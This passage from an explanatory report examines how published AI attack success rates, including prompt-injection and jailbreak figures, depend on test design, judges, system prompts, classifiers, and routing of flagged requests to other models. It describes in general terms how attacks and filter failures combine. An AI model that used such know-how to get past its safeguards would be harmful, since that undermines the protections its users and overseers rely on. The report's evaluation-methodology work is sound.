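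Readers can add up the differences reported in successive model cards only if the test stays the same. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* warns that its results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards because the evaluations have changed. Anthropic likewise updated its multi-turn tests for Claude Sonnet 5 to keep up with new kinds of misuse. Such updates make a test more relevant, but comparing a new model with an older one then requires running the older model on the new test.

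The third row concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. The figures come from Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that summarises Anthropic's system card. They support ranking Fable 5 as more resistant than Opus 4.8, but how often attacks succeed depends on what the rate counts. If Fable 5's 0.41 percent is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded, attacks on it rarely work. If it is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and attempts are independent with equal chances, an attacker with 200 tries would succeed at least once 56 percent of the time against Fable 5 and 99 percent against Opus 4.8.

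None of the figures can be compared across rows, even to rank them, because the tests use different attacks and each company applies its own rules. OpenAI's evaluations hub describes an automated grader that checks responses against OpenAI's policy and its Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. Anthropic tests against its own Usage Policy, and Google against its own safety policies. A company with more permissive rules could report a lower rate for the same responses.

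A new model can also do worse than its predecessors on one test but not on another. Anthropic reports in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model handled isolated harmful requests slightly less well than its recent predecessors, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

### A model and the product built on it

A bare model is the trained model without extra instructions or filters. A deployed product may add a system prompt, classifiers that block requests or responses, and rules for particular accounts. OpenAI describes three layers: the model's own refusals, safety classifiers, and offline detection of misuse. Offline detection cannot affect an ordinary attack success rate if it acts only after the user has received the response.

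Testers have to measure a product's attack success rate with its model and filter running together, because the rate depends on how often both fail on the same attack. If the model complies with 10 percent of attacks and the filter misses 10 percent, multiplying the two rates gives 1 percent, which is correct only if the failures are independent. The actual rate could be anywhere from 0 percent, if the two never fail on the same attack, to 10 percent, if they always do.

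Claude Fable 5's classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026), customers can have Fable 5 either refuse flagged requests or pass them to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic says that Fable 5 therefore performs similarly to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that outside testers have handled these substitute answers differently in tests of ability. Artificial Analysis included them in its scores. Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. In the Agents' Last Exam test, the software recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, not in the response, so a tester who saved only the responses could have missed it.

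The same choices would affect an attack success rate, and a table could label any of the resulting rates "Fable 5". Suppose the classifiers flag 90 percent of attacks, Opus 4.8 complies with 5 percent of those, and Fable 5 complies with 20 percent of the rest. If Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests, the success rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 6.5 percent. If the product refuses every flagged request, the rate is 2 percent. If the tester counts only the attacks that Fable 5 answered, the rate is 20 percent.

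Safeguards can also change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards after release to reduce false positives. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic kept Fable 5's safeguards but began allowing searches for vulnerabilities in source code at all access levels. A benchmark in which such searches count as harmful would record more successful attacks because of this policy change.

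System prompts also affect attack success rates. Anthropic found that the safety instructions on claude.ai, its chat service, improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that the company adds a fixed safety prompt and input filters even for developers who use the model through its programming interface. An outsider who sends Grok 4 Fast a request without a system prompt is therefore still testing the model with these safeguards. On Google Cloud, by contrast, customers can write their own system instructions and pair them with content filters, so two products built on the same Gemini model may have quite different rates.

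Measured attack success rates may also depend on which account sends the requests. OpenAI applies more cautious rules to accounts it assesses as higher risk. A tester who sends hundreds of jailbreaks from one account could end up measuring those rules instead of the ones most users encounter.

A developer who plans to add safeguards needs the bare model's attack success rate, while someone choosing a chat service needs the product's. Comparing one bare model with a rival's filtered product can occasionally still show which has the lower rate. If the bare model's rate is lower on the same test, adding a filter that only blocks responses will keep it lower, because such a filter cannot raise the rate. This does not hold if the filter passes requests to another model, which may answer something that the first would have refused.

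### Several companies' models under one protocol

Independent researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing every model themselves. Desai and colleagues did this with their 53 open and closed models from 31 families. They used a temperature of 1, gave no worked examples and sampled at most 1,000 items from each benchmark. The humanities benchmark described earlier also used one procedure for several companies' models, and the large gaps between their rates support ranking them on that benchmark's own rewritten requests.

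Different benchmarks can rank models differently even under a common protocol. In Desai and colleagues' data, the correlations between rankings on refusal benchmarks varied widely, and many were close to zero or negative. Some refusal benchmarks do rank models similarly, since HarmBench and SORRY-Bench agreed much better in the eight-benchmark study. Because refusal may have several dimensions, Desai and colleagues do not attribute the weak correlations to poor benchmark construction. They found similar patterns among models released before and after October 2024.

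Companies may also choose a benchmark that measures something else. BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, is often the only bias test reported with recent commercial releases. Desai and colleagues found that its accuracy score ranks models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests. Many BBQ questions don't give enough information to answer them, so the correct response is that nobody can tell. A model may get such a question wrong because it relies on a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

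Desai and colleagues compared their results with HELM's for the three models and 14 benchmarks that both studies covered. The average rank correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on the other four, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples of the expected answer format. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so both averages are rough. They dropped those four benchmarks, along with four others on which the best model was barely ahead of the median one.

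The study covers only single-turn tasks, so it cannot show how well models resist attacks in longer conversations. Its results support ranking the models on each benchmark, under that benchmark's own scoring. A claim about how much attack success rates differ between models would also need evidence that the judge makes the same errors on every model.

### What to report with a rate

A reader who wants to compare two published rates needs the following information about each:

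- **The requests and the policy that defines a violation.** Under different readings of the ten political requests, the same answers gave rates from 0 to 90 percent.
- **How the testers collected the requests.** A test built from an older model's failures makes the next model look safer even if it isn't.
- **The rate for each model, with the number of requests and a confidence interval.** An increase of 1.17 points could be a doubling, a trivial change or chance.
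- **The number of attempts and what the rate counts.** For an attacker with 200 tries, 0.41 percent could mean almost no chance of success or better than even odds.
- **The judge and its errors on each model's responses.** Two common judges showed biases of up to 24 percent across versions of one model.
- **The chat template, system prompt and numerical format.** Reasonable choices moved one attack's success rate between 47 and 85 percent.
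- **The safeguards, their date and the treatment of substitute answers.** In the invented test of Fable 5, the rate was 2, 6.5 or 20 percent depending on how the tester handled flagged requests.
- **The refusal rate on harmless requests.** Without it, the model that was worse at both tasks looked safer by 17 points.
- **The result for every request.** Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logged data from earlier work were not detailed enough to reanalyse. Desai and colleagues have published their results item by item, so others can recalculate the rates after removing doubtful requests.
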